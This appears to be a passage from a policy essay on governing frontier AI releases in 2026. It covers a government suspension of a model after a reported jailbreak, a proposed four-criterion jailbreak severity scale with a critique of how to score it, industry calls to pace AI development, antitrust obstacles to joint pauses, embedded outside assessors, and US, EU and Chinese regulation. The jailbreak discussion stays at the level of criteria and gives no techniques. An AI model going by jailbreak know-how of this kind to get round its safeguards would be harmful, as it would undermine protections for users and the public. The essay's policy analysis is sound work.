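The public evidence better supports the charge of arbitrariness. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, there was little to correct. The government could change this assessment by publishing evidence that the technique unlocked more than Anthropic described.

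Compliance with the directive was easy to check because anyone could see that the models were offline. But the directive bound only one developer, and it showed how a company might hurt a rival. Amazon develops its own models, though as a large investor in Anthropic it also stood to lose from the suspension. Companies now know that reporting a jailbreak of a competitor's model to the right official may take it off the market. That gives them a reason to test each other's models, which is useful, but also a reason to exaggerate what they find.

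A penalty can still make restraint worthwhile if companies can predict it. In the two-developer game described earlier, where a developer that releases early suffers a harm of 0.5 itself, waiting is the better choice if the expected penalty is above 1.5. A 40% chance of a suspension that lowers the developer's payoff by 5 would be enough. But if that chance depends on a company's relationship with the White House, the company can reduce it by hiring lobbyists instead of improving its safeguards.

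### A common scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners to draft a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed four criteria in June. The last column of the table shows how they apply to Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives an attacker much more than existing tools do | Low, if other models could do the same |
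| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Several flaws, but only routine defensive work by Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill and few attempts | Unknown |
| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | Experts found it within days, but had not published it |

With such a scale, Anthropic and the government could at least have argued about the same questions on 12 June. The June draft didn't specify how to combine the scores, though, and a poor method could rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. If each criterion runs from 0 to 10, a well-known trick that unlocks almost nothing might score 1 for capability gain and 9, 9 and 10 on the other criteria, for a total of 29. A secret technique that lets a skilled group attack power grids might score 10 for capability gain and 3, 4 and 2 on the others, for a total of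 19. Adding or multiplying the scores ranks the harmless trick higher. A better rule would be to ignore any jailbreak with a low capability gain and rank the rest by the other three criteria.

Capability gain is also measured against the moving baseline discussed earlier. As other companies release stronger models, the same jailbreak gets a lower score, so a developer could leave a jailbreak open in December that it would have had to fix in June. The drafters could prevent this by comparing each jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date.

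The scale doesn't bind anyone yet. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. The other companies did not publicly commit to a response. Outsiders could check compliance fairly easily, because they can repeat a reported jailbreak and see whether it still works. A developer could abuse the scale by giving low scores to jailbreaks of its own models and high scores to jailbreaks of its rivals' models, so someone independent should do the scoring.

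### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems carry out AI research.

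The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made that day, with 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, and notes that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

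None of the letter's signatories promised to slow down. They asked for tools that might make a slowdown possible later, so the letter contains no commitment that anyone could break or check, which made it easier to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter but wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

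The letter is still evidence about the premise that rivals cannot bind each other, because senior people at competing companies described the problem in almost the same terms as the economic models. Knowing that rivals would also prefer to wait could be enough to make a developer wait in the assurance game described earlier, though not in the prisoner's dilemma.

The signatories were also concerned with how fast companies build AI, but a company could slow its research and still release a finished model with weak safeguards.

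### What antitrust law allows

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had expressed support within nine hours. But an agreement between competitors to sell less or delay sales may be illegal.

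Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning the court won't consider any justification. The standard examples are fixing prices and limiting output, and a joint pause looks very much like a limit on output.

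Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from them. But few company lawyers would want to test that in court, since a company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused.

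The features that would make a pause work also make it legally riskier. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge in court, but none can be sure that its rivals will wait. If the companies commit to a pause, notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating, they create evidence of the kind of agreement the law forbids. In an intermediate design, each company would sign a separate contract with an auditor, who would test the models and decide when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

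Staged release may not require the riskiest kind of agreement among developers, a promise that nobody will release before a certain date. Developers could instead share information about jailbreaks, which limits nobody's sales. They could also agree on a minimum standard for safeguards, like the DNA synthesis companies' screening standard, and each could release a model as soon as it met the standard. Both agreements should be considerably easier to defend than a promise about release dates.

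Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need an exemption or a new law to begin its safety work. They were partly talking about different things, since a company can strengthen its own safeguards without permission but can't safely negotiate joint limits without it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, dared both companies to slow down voluntarily and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control.

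Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make those products. They argue that the chief executives' public replies of 12 September amounted to an agreement to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules. Public support for an essay seems to be weak evidence of a working agreement, because it set no dates, limits or penalties. The suit could still discourage companies from discussing the details that would make an agreement effective.

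The suspicion behind the suit is reasonable. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A joint slowdown can preserve the leader's position, and an expensive common standard can keep out smaller competitors. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

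Official guidance may be a better solution. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would judge by the rule of reason. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. But guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits or state prosecutors. Congress could do that with a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from liability. An article in Lawfare suggests modelling one on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats.

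### Assessors inside the companies

An agreement does little if nobody can check that companies are following it, so the first step in Amodei's plan was to give outside evaluators lasting access to each company, similar to what employees have, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and promised to do the same.

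In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

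In November METR publicly said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which showed that the assessors were willing to contradict their host. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Competition can therefore limit what the public learns even when assessors see everything.

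Assessors with access to the records of release decisions, as well as to the models, could answer some questions about the 2026 releases that outsiders can't. They could find out whether Anthropic had written down a pass mark for Fable 5's safeguards before the final tests, or whether OpenAI's leaders discussed rivals' models when they approved GPT-6 Astra.

Amodei compared the assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release. The arrangement also covers only developers that volunteer. But the arrangement is difficult to use against a competitor as long as assessors who work at several companies keep each one's secrets from the others.

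### Laws that bind every developer

A law can apply to all developers in a market and back inspections with penalties. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that earn billions. The law turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but each company still writes its own. A developer that expects to struggle with a strict rule can adopt a looser one if it publishes and explains the change.

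In September, the lawmakers behind frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked developers to adopt a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" without waiting for further legislation. According to the California Senate, the companies would negotiate the framework jointly and third parties would verify it. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But a letter from state legislators does not protect developers from federal antitrust law, and the subscribers filed their suit two weeks later.

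Proposals in Congress range from safety testing to Senator Bernie Sanders' push to make the most advanced AI illegal. Amodei called for mandatory testing and audits in June, shortly before the government suspended Fable 5. President Trump and most Republicans rejected the September calls for regulation. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

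The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to send the EU's AI Office a safety report before they release a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

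These rules apply to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, including open-weight models, so they come closer to binding all rivals than anything in the United States does. They don't set a waiting period or require a developer to give defenders access first. A developer can also avoid them for a while by releasing a model everywhere except Europe. European defenders would then lack the model while attackers elsewhere learned to use it.

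Rules that bind everyone can still favour large companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion and 10% for one with revenue of $100 million. California reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Exempting smaller developers from those duties is safe only as long as they can't build equally dangerous models.

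### Developers outside the agreement

American companies and regulators can't make a Chinese developer wait. Amodei acknowledged that US companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, and warned that if they slowed down more, Chinese projects would "pull ahead". But even a slowdown that preserves the lead can shorten the head start that defenders get. Suppose an American company gives defenders a new capability six months before an open-weight model offers it to everyone. If a joint slowdown delays the American model by three months and the open-weight developer keeps its schedule, the head start shrinks to three months. It shrinks less if the open-weight developer depends on copying the leaders, because it then slows down too.

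Delaying a general release doesn't have this drawback, as long as defenders still get the model on time. An agreement on the safeguards required for public access would therefore be easier to reconcile with foreign competition than an agreement to build more slowly.

Amodei suggested several possible agreements with China, from easier to harder. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could require tests for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be the most difficult. Required testing would affect releases most directly, but it would have to cover open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw one after publication if it fails a test. Chinese regulation may be moving in a compatible direction. In November, China's economic planning agency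 said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

Strict control of American models can also make foreign open-weight models more attractive. Willison (2026) quoted an open letter arguing that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and found this concern understandable after what happened to Fable 5. A hospital or a foreign government that builds its defences on a hosted American model risks having the US government switch it off within hours. It can avoid that risk by downloading a Chinese model, but attackers can download the same model.
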